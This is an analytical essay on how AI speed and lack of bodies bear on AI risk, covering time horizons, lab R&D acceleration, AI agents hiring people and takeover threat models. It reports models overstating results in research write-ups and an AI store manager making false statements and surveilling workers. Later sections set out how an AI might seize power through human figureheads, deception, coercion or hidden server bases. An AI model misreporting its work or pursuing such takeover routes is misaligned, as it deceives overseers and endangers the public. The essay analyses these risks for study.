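A typical adult reads about 240 words a minute, so a 500-word page takes about two minutes. At Amodei's figure of a couple of seconds a page, a model reads around 60 times as fast. A model that produces 50 tokens a second writes about 20 times as fast as a quick typist, but this is about six times the speed of human thought, which Epoch AI puts at 380 words a minute.

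Some products are much faster. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* (February 2026) describes a small programming model that writes more than 1,000 tokens a second, about 120 times the pace of human thought, on unusually large chips made by Cerebras. In the same month, Anthropic began selling a fast mode for its Claude Opus 4.6 model, which writes up to 2.5 times as fast for six times the price. This steep price for serial speed is consistent with Erdil's analysis.

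Models also write a great deal before they finish anything. If a model had to write in sequence all the tokens that GPT-5 used on an hour's worth of human software work, the job would take this long:

| Writing speed | With 100,000 tokens | With 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens a second | 33 minutes (1.8 times human speed) | 5.6 hours (0.2 times human speed) |
| 1,000 tokens a second | 1.7 minutes (36 times human speed) | 17 minutes (3.6 times human speed) |

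These times are rough, because some of the tokens are probably text that the model reads, which takes less time than writing, and because the table leaves out any time spent waiting for programs to run. Still, a model that writes far faster than any typist can take longer than a person to do the same job.

### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon, sounds like a measure of speed but isn't one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve to the results:

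$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time people need for a task, and $\beta$ measures how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon $h$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The AI's own working time doesn't appear in the formula. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of METR's researchers, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The model itself might take 20 minutes or all day to do a task that takes people that long.

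*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons double about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. Models can therefore complete much longer chains of dependent steps without going wrong, which matters for any plan, including a harmful one. But a model that thought at human speed could have the same horizon.

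The growth rate is more reliable than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the calculation to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too long or too short by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's.

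METR's tasks also leave out most of the things that would slow a fast mind down. METR acknowledges in its 2025 paper that the tasks involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with, seldom limit resources, rarely punish mistakes and mostly take place in surroundings that don't change while the model thinks. The tasks have still been a fair guide to which model is better than which, so Witkin goes too far in *Against the METR graph* in arguing that, because of these and other flaws, we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will soon replace workers or endanger anyone. But the tasks can't show whether fast thought becomes fast action, because they involve so little waiting.

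AI manages much shorter tasks inside companies than in tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents could complete 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate was 35%. Naam uses figures like these in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that real work is messier than the tests and that the gap is widening. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give the agents and may have chosen harder or easier ones as the models improved.

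### Four and a half minutes in 2010

Automated trading is the clearest example of speed causing harm without much intelligence. On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, in what is now called the flash crash. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staffs of the two US market regulators, reconstructs the event from trading records.

Prices were already falling that day because of worries about Greek debt. An investment firm then used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm set the program to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

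| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:45:27 | The price of the futures falls by more than 5% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second, trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software stops trading for five seconds, after which the price starts to recover |
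| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The traders' computers were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the trading volume. The program tied its sales to volume, so it sold even faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, while a sale of similar size earlier that year had taken more than five hours.

This strongly supports the speed view, at least in markets. None of the programs was clever or had goals of its own, and people had too little time to work out what was happening, let alone agree on a response. The regulators took nearly five months to publish their full explanation, and not everyone accepted it. US prosecutors later partly blamed Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader who had placed large orders he intended to cancel.

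Slower parts of the system limited the damage. Some shares had changed hands for a penny and others for $100,000, but the exchanges canceled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60% away from their 2:40 levels. They could do this partly because a share sale at the time took three business days to become final. People could undo much of the damage because it was still confined to computer records. That won't always be possible, and a single crash can't show how often speed causes such failures or whether more intelligent programs would make them rarer.

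### Attacks on computer networks

The evidence from hacking is more mixed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on November 24, 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and the agency thought good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

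So speed mainly let the attackers do familiar things more often. Thinking 100 times faster doesn't help an attacker get past a login that requires a code from the owner's phone. The agency's account also doesn't separate the effect of speed from the effects of price or the number of copies. A thousand slow copies trying a thousand networks would be persistent too. And the account describes attacks that somebody noticed, by people who often used cheap models, so it is weaker evidence about the best models or the most careful attackers.

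Finding flaws in software seems to have sped up far more than fixing them. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of serious flaws this year, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its AI, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That means about 4% were marked as fixed.

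The count may overstate the problem. Some of the reports were presumably recent, some flaws will matter little, and maintainers may have fixed others that are still listed as open. But the count is consistent with what we know about how flaws get fixed. Someone has to confirm that a flaw is real, write a repair that doesn't break anything else, and release it, and then everyone who uses the software has to install it. AI can help with the repair, but it can't make users such as hospitals restart their servers to install it.

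Here the bottleneck adds to the danger, because only the defenders have to wait for other people.

### The pace of research at Anthropic

AI research falls between tasks limited by the speed of thought and tasks limited by outside processes. An agent can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment may then occupy thousands of chips for days. Faster AI research could also produce systems that speed up the research further.

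The most thorough study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

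Overall, METR estimated a speed-up of about two, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. The estimated speed-up was larger than many people expected. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the thought experiment about three companies, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

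There are several reasons to be cautious about this speed-up. According to Rodriguez, Toby Ord pointed out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability, and that allowing for this reduces the speed-up to about 1.4. The index covers work that is easy to grade, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found faster progress on three of four measures by April, and traced it to models that reason at length before they answer. Some of the acceleration therefore came from models taking longer over each task.

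Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would help other companies go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR says the hidden evidence made it take the result more seriously, but readers can't see that evidence to judge for themselves.

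Anthropic's staff reported a much bigger effect on their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains are not the same as gains for the whole company.

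Even if the staff were right, Anthropic would already have most of the benefit of faster assistants. By Amdahl's law, making part of the work 12 times faster would double the overall pace if that part had taken about 55% of the time. Infinitely fast assistants would then raise the pace to only 2.2 times its old level, because the rest of the work would take as long as before. But METR looked for limits of this kind in algorithms, chips and data, and saw none that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible limits changed several times as it learned more.

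The amount of code produced is also evidence about whether other work limits the gains from faster coding. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher achieves. Suppose coding had taken half of a researcher's time, and each project still needed the same amounts of code and other work. Even if coding then took no time, the researcher could finish at most twice as many projects and produce at most twice as much code. An eightfold increase suggests that researchers can replace some of the other work with code, for instance by trying an idea instead of debating it.

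The argument assumes that code is as good and concise as it used to be. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. A commenter on Kwa's note described a less impressive possibility, in which a team tests more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often, so much of the extra code goes into ideas that nobody keeps.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's figures show an even larger gap between activity and progress. In May 2026 its agents did about half an eight-hour workday of work per researcher each day, and by October they did 5.7 workdays. Yet on OpenAI's version of the capabilities index, its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimated for the field since late 2024, though the two rates come from different versions of the index. Most of the agents arrived near the end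 of the period, so the average could hide a recent acceleration.

OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. A researcher willing to make that trade thinks the agents make each remaining team member at least 1.7 times as productive. That is much closer to METR's estimate for Anthropic than to the twelvefold gain in the Slack polls.

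Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in October 2026. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing and organizational investment. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that the model's documentation lists Google DeepMind's warning thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

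Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, gave a different impression a few weeks later. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. The situation may have changed, or AI may help a lot without yet changing the overall rate of progress. The October figures deserve more weight for now because an executive's remark in an interview isn't a measurement.

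| What increased | By how much |
|---|---|
| Agent work per OpenAI researcher, May to October 2026 | 11 times |
| Productivity that Anthropic's staff report for themselves | 12 times |
| Code merged per day at Anthropic | 8 times |
| Pace of progress at Anthropic | 1.9 times |
| Pace of progress at OpenAI | 1.2 times |
| Pace of progress at Google DeepMind | No significant change |

Activity has grown about tenfold while the pace of progress has at most roughly doubled, as the bottleneck view predicts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) gives a reason why the gap might persist. As agents take over the easier tasks, the ones that are hard to automate fill more of each researcher's week, and computing power may run short. But a doubling would still mean two years of progress in one, which is what people concerned about speed worry about.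 If that pace continued, safety researchers would have half as long to examine each level of capability.

### Where more thinking time did not help

Some failures of AI systems doing research have little to do with waiting. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had never seen. Each model could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the problem. They already knew about the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of whether models can invent such a method.

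*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in *AI as Normal Technology*, describes a similar result. Agents tried to answer two research questions that people had already answered in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had worked on the original projects rejected both of their papers. The agents had stopped with time left and more than half of their budget unspent, so working faster would not have made the papers better.

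METR found a similar weakness in judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. All three results involve few problems or few models, and better models keep arriving. But they suggest that some of the delay the bottleneck view attributes to the physical world is really due to models' lack of skill. If so, that part of the delay could disappear quickly as models improve, even though experiments would still take as long.

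METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with a single task, but random assignment makes it better evidence than people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. The models differ in ability as well as speed, so the result doesn't show how much speed alone contributed.

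The company figures also reflect advantages of having many copies, and human-speed copies would provide many of those advantages too. OpenAI's 5.7 workdays are equivalent to about two agents running around the clock for each researcher, and two-thirds of its researchers run at least four at once during busy periods. An Anthropic researcher told METR that people find promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which ones work. A better test of speed would give researchers the same model at two speeds, which Anthropic's fast mode should make fairly easy.

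### Scientists' growing backlogs

Outside computing, AI seems to help scientists think of experiments faster than they can run them. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT's FutureTech research group. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

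Saving seven hours in a 45-hour week means finishing the same work only about 1.2 times as fast, even though AI can write a page in seconds. The figures are also scientists' own estimates, with no comparison group, from a survey by a company that sells AI. The averages combine scientists who work mainly at a computer with those who work mainly in a laboratory, and the two groups may have had quite different experiences.

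The backlogs support the bottleneck view, but less clearly than they seem to, because a laboratory's backlog can grow even while it tests more hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory used to think of ten hypotheses a month and test all ten. With AI it thinks of 15 and tests 12. Its backlog grows by three a month, although it is testing 20% more than before. It may also be choosing better hypotheses to test. A laboratory that thinks of 100 hypotheses a month and tests the best ten leaves 90 untested, but it will probably discover more than a laboratory that thinks of only ten and tests them all.

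## Whether AI systems need bodies to gain power

Many scientists who use AI can now think of experiments faster than they can carry them out. AI systems without bodies would have the same problem with anything they wanted to do in the physical world, including seizing a country. Amodei thinks his country of geniuses would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, and he calls the geniuses' lack of bodies the best possible counterargument.

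### Amodei's and Karnofsky's replies

Amodei answers that the AI could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and speed up robotics research or build a fleet of robots. He also doubts that effective control requires a physical presence, because people already do many things on behalf of others they have never met.

These replies depend on each other. Hijacked cars could block roads or run people over, but they can't repair a power line, and their owners would soon disconnect them. A fleet of robots could do much more, but until AI systems have factories that run without people, humans would have to supply the parts and assemble the first robots, perhaps without knowing what they were for. The early stages of a takeover would therefore depend mainly on AI's ability to act through people, which is Amodei's last reply.

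Karnofsky makes a similar case by imagining a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, who want to bring down our civilization and can reach us only through the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and therefore about disembodied AI. Either group could operate robots and military equipment remotely, and recruit people through deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment once it was in charge. A recruit could buy land and rent servers for an AI base in his own name, which would make the base hard for the authorities to recognize. Once the base had enough weapons and allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

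Comparing AI systems to people on another planet understates how vulnerable the systems are to us, because they run on computers that we can reach and electricity that we supply. The comparison also understates their advantages. Unlike strangers from another planet, AI systems start inside companies, with passwords that the companies gave them and colleagues who are used to following their suggestions.

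### Does intelligence need a body?

People who say that AI needs a body may mean that it needs one to be intelligent, to control people and events, or to survive without humans. These claims often appear as a single objection, but each needs different evidence, and someone can reject the claim about intelligence while accepting the one about survival.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s on that human intelligence depends on bodily skills and practical familiarity that nobody can write down as rules. Around 1990, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that engineers should build intelligence up from machines that sense and act in the world. Some researchers still believe that advanced AI has to learn through a body, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*.

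The general claim that intelligence requires a body now looks false. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Someone sympathetic to Dreyfus could answer that Claude borrowed its understanding from text written by people with bodies. That may be right, but the borrowed understanding was enough to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and where an ability came from hardly matters to how dangerous it is. Mathematics is about the least physical subject there is, however, and the claim remains much more plausible for skills such as picking up an egg.

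### AI agents that hire people

AI systems have already begun to act through people. RentAHuman, a website that opened in early February 2026, lets AI agents search for people by skill and location and pay them for tasks. According to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), each agent usually works for a company or developer who connected it to the site. One agent offered $100 for holding up a sign that said an AI had paid for it. Semafor reports that another, which was helping to run a convention, noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

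Far more people have offered to work for AI agents on RentAHuman than the agents have sought to hire. Soon after its launch, the site claimed more than 81,000 registered workers and around 80 active agents, according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. It now advertises more than 787,000 profiles. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter looked for work there for two days and earned nothing.

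Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 job listings that were public on one website on February 20. The listings had drawn more than 50,000 applications, but only 37 were marked as completed, and 35 of those had no record of anyone filling the job. Software had posted 99 of the listings through the site's automated channels. A person could have been directing the software in any of these cases, and the count excludes any listings that AI agents posted through the site's ordinary web pages.

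By the end of May the market was larger but still small. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, found 779 genuine task listings. The site labeled 72 of them as coming from an agent or bot, and these were posted under only 20 names. Requesters had already canceled more than half of the 779. About half of the 779 required some action in the physical world. Two rival markets were nearly empty.

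The labels may be wrong in either case. In February the site had labeled all 99 listings posted by software as coming from a human, so workers had no reliable way to tell whether they were working for an AI. That matters more for a takeover than the small number of jobs, because people can't refuse to help an AI if they don't know they are helping one. Mehta and Deshkumar also found listings for fraud, impersonation and scouting out places, at a median price of $25 per worker. Seven simple rules would have flagged 52 listings with one false alarm, but the site had no such screening. Rules like these would miss a harmful job divided into innocent-looking errands, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends filters that consider how tasks combine. It also warns against generalizing about abuse until researchers have studied more platforms over longer periods.

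Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, has put AI agents in charge of whole businesses. It gave an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and authority over a café in Stockholm, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers without help. In San Francisco, the company gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and a three-year lease, with instructions to open a shop and make a profit. Luna hired two full-time workers.

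Luna has not managed its shop well. According to the OECD incident report *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), it made false statements about what it had done, watched its employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan by mistake. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) describes how one employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts while Luna lost track of the attendance policy it had written. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules, and people at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out. In five months the shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* (2026). People can also influence AI managers. In an earlier trial, Il Sole 24 Ore reports, journalists talked an AI shopkeeper in their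 newsroom into giving away its snacks and a PlayStation 5.

These cases are very small, and the tasks were mostly harmless. They show that AI agents can find, interview and direct people, and that many people are willing to work for them. They are little evidence of whether people would help an AI system against their own government. Andon Labs signed Luna's lease and legally employs the staff, and an AI system acting on its own would need some person or company to do the same. Luna's incompetence is less reassuring, because the next model may be more capable.

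AI agents may also be able to hire equipment. *Import AI 481* (Clark, 2026) describes Petrichor, a startup planning a biology laboratory that would accept experiments from AI agents in plain language and return the results without a person relaying them. If it works, an AI system could do laboratory science without having a robot or persuading a scientist to help.

### Does control need a body?

Dictators rely on soldiers, police and officials, most of whom they never meet, to arrest opponents and carry out other orders. Their control depends on enough people acting physically on their behalf, not on their own strength or presence. Some of these people obey for the pay, some out of conviction, and many because somebody else will punish them if they don't.

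An AI system could join such a chain of command through a human figurehead, much as Cortés ruled for a time through the Aztec emperor. If people found out, banks could freeze its accounts, officials could ignore its orders, and hired workers could quit. A human ruler faces the same dangers but can rely on laws and customs that recognize a human's right to own property and hold office. An AI that acts through people is therefore most secure while they don't know they are working for it, or while they prefer it to the alternatives.

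Acting through people also makes an AI much slower, because it has to wait for them to apply for the job, travel to it and do the work. In a takeover of this kind, fast thought would help mainly with choosing the right people and working out what to say to them.

### Surviving without people

The third claim, that AI needs bodies to survive without humans, is the hardest to dispute. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes this kind of survival as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence". AI is self-sufficient if the AI systems and their machines could keep making more copies of the AI indefinitely after every human had died. They would have to run and repair power stations, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, and construct buildings to house the chips. They would also have to invent replacements for whatever ran out.

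An AI system's self-sufficiency depends on what people have built as well as on how capable the system is. Even a brilliant model wouldn't be self-sufficient if human crews still maintained the power lines and no robots were available to replace them. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes something related but much weaker, a prototype computer virus that researchers built. It uses AI models to break into computers, then runs those models on the computers' own chips. Clark calls the virus self-sustaining. It can spread without a body, but only across machines that people make, power and repair, so it would soon stop running if people were gone.

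Cotra has since divided progress toward full automation into three stages. For any industry, let $Y$ be what people and AI produce together, $Y_{AI}$ what AI and machines would produce if all people stopped working, and $Y_H$ what people would produce without AI.

| Stage | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | $Y_{AI} > 0$ | AI can keep the industry going alone, however badly |
| Parity | $Y_{AI} > Y_H$ | Losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people |
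| Supremacy | $Y_{AI} > Y$ | The industry would produce more without people |

Farming has not reached adequacy, because tractors stand idle without people. Yet without any machines, farmers would probably lose well over 90% of their output. The loss from removing people and the loss from removing machines can add up to more than 100% because people and machines need each other. Chess has reached supremacy, since a human partner only makes a good chess program play worse.

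Cotra thinks the stages matter most in two industries, AI research and AI production, which covers everything from mines and power stations to chip factories. She thinks AI research is close to adequacy, might reach parity a couple of years after that, and might reach supremacy within another year. AI systems could reach all three stages in research without bodies, but they would need bodies for production. AI that has only just become self-sufficient would be at roughly the adequacy stage in production. By the time production reaches supremacy, Cotra expects every country to rely on fully automated armed forces, which would make takeover trivially easy for AI systems that attempted it.

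### The debate between Cotra and Lee

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a 2026 debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee about how soon AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance that it will never happen.

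Cotra and Lee disagree partly about whether today's humanoid robots are limited mainly by their software or their hardware. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of these robots a year, but both debaters agree that they aren't very useful yet. Cotra suspects that the main problem is software, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful quite suddenly. Lee accepts that AI might have the necessary mental abilities within 10 years but doubts that there would be enough good robot bodies for it to use.

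Lee's first example is hands. Dancing is fairly easy for robots, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force, and a human hand has a great many touch sensors and can move in many ways. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentions a recent argument by Brooks that engineers don't even have sensors that could record what hands feel, so they can't collect the data to train a robot. She also gives the usual reply that self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make up for seeing less well than we do, and robot hands might use other sensors in the same way. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if somebody redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. That would be easier in new factories that AI designed for its own robots than in existing ones.

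Lee puts more weight on repair. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and break down after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. This difference is crucial for AI that has to survive without people, because its robots must also build their own replacements. Suppose making a robot takes $B$ days of robot work, including a share of the mining and power generation, and each robot lasts $L$ working days. A fleet that stays the same size then spends $B/L$ of its time on replacements. If $B$ is 100 days and robots last 3,650 days, this is less than 3%. If they last 100 days, the fleet spends all its time replacing itself, and if they last any less, it shrinks. Today's robots can be useful long before they can sustain their own numbers, because people make the replacements.

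Lee and Cotra are closer on scale than their forecasts suggest. Six years before the debate, Lee saw sidewalk robots delivering lunches on a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. He expects 10 to 20 years between the first humanoid robot with all the necessary qualities and a fleet of 100 million to a billion. Cotra asks whether we should extrapolate once production of good robots starts doubling every year, and Lee agrees that manufacturing growth is fairly predictable after it begins. Starting from 10,000 robots in the first year, annual doubling would produce 5 million in nine years, 100 million in a little over 13 and a billion in nearly 17. Those figures fit Lee's range, and they also fit Cotra's 10 years if a few million robots are enough and the robots on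 sale today count as the start of the trend.

Lee and Cotra also differ over *tacit knowledge*, which workers have but nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on much of this work, because more chip production would be very profitable, and that AI may also become good enough at learning to work out the rest from textbooks and experiments. Lee wonders whether replacing the workers would make the factories produce more, and Collier points out that there is less reason to automate the many obscure suppliers further up the supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose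 robots to do those suppliers' work, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time.

Lee's example is a sudden disappearance, though, and AI systems planning a takeover could instead keep the Taiwanese engineers at work, and learn from them, for as long as necessary. This would make tacit knowledge a weaker obstacle than in Lee's example, where it is a strong one because the AI loses all its people overnight.

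Cotra also thinks AI might skip robots altogether. Highly intelligent systems in a data center could direct laboratory work that led to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. She says it is hard to justify giving this a very low probability. Lee doesn't rule it out, but he thinks it could take decades. He compares it to flight, where engineers have built planes that outperform birds in some ways but are nowhere near building a machine that uses as little energy as a bird and can land on a branch. This disagreement accounts for some of the gap between their forecasts, and evidence from existing robots helps less here than on their other disagreements.

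The mathematical results of 2026 fit Cotra's expectation that AI's mental abilities will grow quickly, but they aren't evidence about robot hardware such as elbow motors. Lee's caution about hardware seems reasonable, although his examples come from businesses that had to make a profit on each lunch or taxi ride, and a government or an AI company in a race might accept large losses. Both Cotra and Lee would change their forecasts if the number, cost and reliability of humanoid robots changed faster or slower than they expect. Lee treats humanoids as the main warning sign because without them he expects cheaper specialized machines to do 95 to 99% of each job, with a person nearby to do the rest.

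### People with cameras and earpieces

Cotra asks Lee to imagine a case between full dependence on people and none, in which a thousand unskilled people sustain an AI population. They wear cameras on their heads and earpieces through which the AI tells them what to do, so they don't need to know anything about making chips. Lee thinks such a society would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

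Lee thinks an AI would need far more than a thousand bodies. He first guesses tens of millions, and later says it could be anything from millions to hundreds of millions. Cotra explains that she is imagining millions of robots, with people filling the gaps, and asks whether only thousands of the workers could be human. Lee still says no, because the gaps are in too many places. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile, and others have to climb telephone poles and drag cables through crawl spaces all over the world. He adds that if an AI needed only a thousand bodies, it could manage with robots that broke down every week.

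The number of workers AI depends on determines how much power they have. Cotra guesses that it now depends on tens of millions of people. Once it needs only hundreds or thousands, she says, a takeover could rely on people who had been coerced or had willingly changed sides. Controlling tens of millions would be more like governing a country, because they need food, doctors and schools, talk to each other, and can go on strike. Still, human governments have forced populations of that size to work, mostly by using some of the people to control the others.

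Supervision would not be the limiting factor even if AI systems thought only at human speed. Giving each of 20 million workers their own AI supervisor would take 20 million copies, which is within the range that Chan and colleagues estimate OpenAI's computers could already run.

### Which kinds of takeover need bodies

| Kind of takeover | What AI needs in the physical world |
|---|---|
| People hand over more and more decisions | Officials and employees who keep following its advice |
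| AI rules through a human leader or faction | Soldiers, police and officials who obey that leader |
| AI threatens disaster unless people submit | Access to networks, or a few helpers with a laboratory |
| AI defeats united human opposition by force | Very large numbers of armed machines |
| AI kills everyone and continues without them | Full self-sufficiency |

If people willingly hand power to an AI system, it needs neither robots nor hostility to gain that power. Zvi describes a running argument in November 2026 over "Handoverism", the accusation that AI companies, Anthropic in particular, are planning to hand power to AI. An AI system could also rule through a human faction without robots, provided the faction has enough armed people, as Cortés's local allies did.

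Threats are less certain to work. An AI system that could shut down power grids or release a disease might extract concessions without an army, but people could respond by switching off data centers, and a threat that would also destroy the AI's own electricity supply isn't very credible. Bodies matter a great deal once people are united against AI and know that they are, because no one will then act on its behalf. Conquest would require armed machines and people or robots to maintain them.

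For an AI system that wants to keep existing, killing everyone makes sense only after it becomes self-sufficient. Its dependence on people would protect us from deliberate extinction for decades if Lee's forecast is right, and perhaps for less than a decade if Cotra's is. It wouldn't protect us from being ruled, since an AI system that needs millions of workers has good reason to keep them alive and obedient. It also wouldn't restrain a terrorist who used an obedient model to make a disease, or an AI system whose goals didn't require it to survive.

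## What robot bodies add to the danger and how they limit it

An AI system would need an enormous number of machines to defeat united human opposition or to keep running after everyone had died. Robots could physically injure people, a danger that software alone doesn't pose. They would also be easier to deal with than software in some ways, because each robot is in one place, where people can count it, lock it in or wait for its battery to run down.

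### Four kinds of risk

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, sort the risks from AI with a physical body into physical, informational, economic and social ones.

| Kind of risk | One of their examples | What the body adds |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Someone tricks the AI in a commercial robot into setting off explosives | The harm is immediate and often permanent |
| Informational | A government follows people's movements through robots' cameras and microphones | The sensors can move around |
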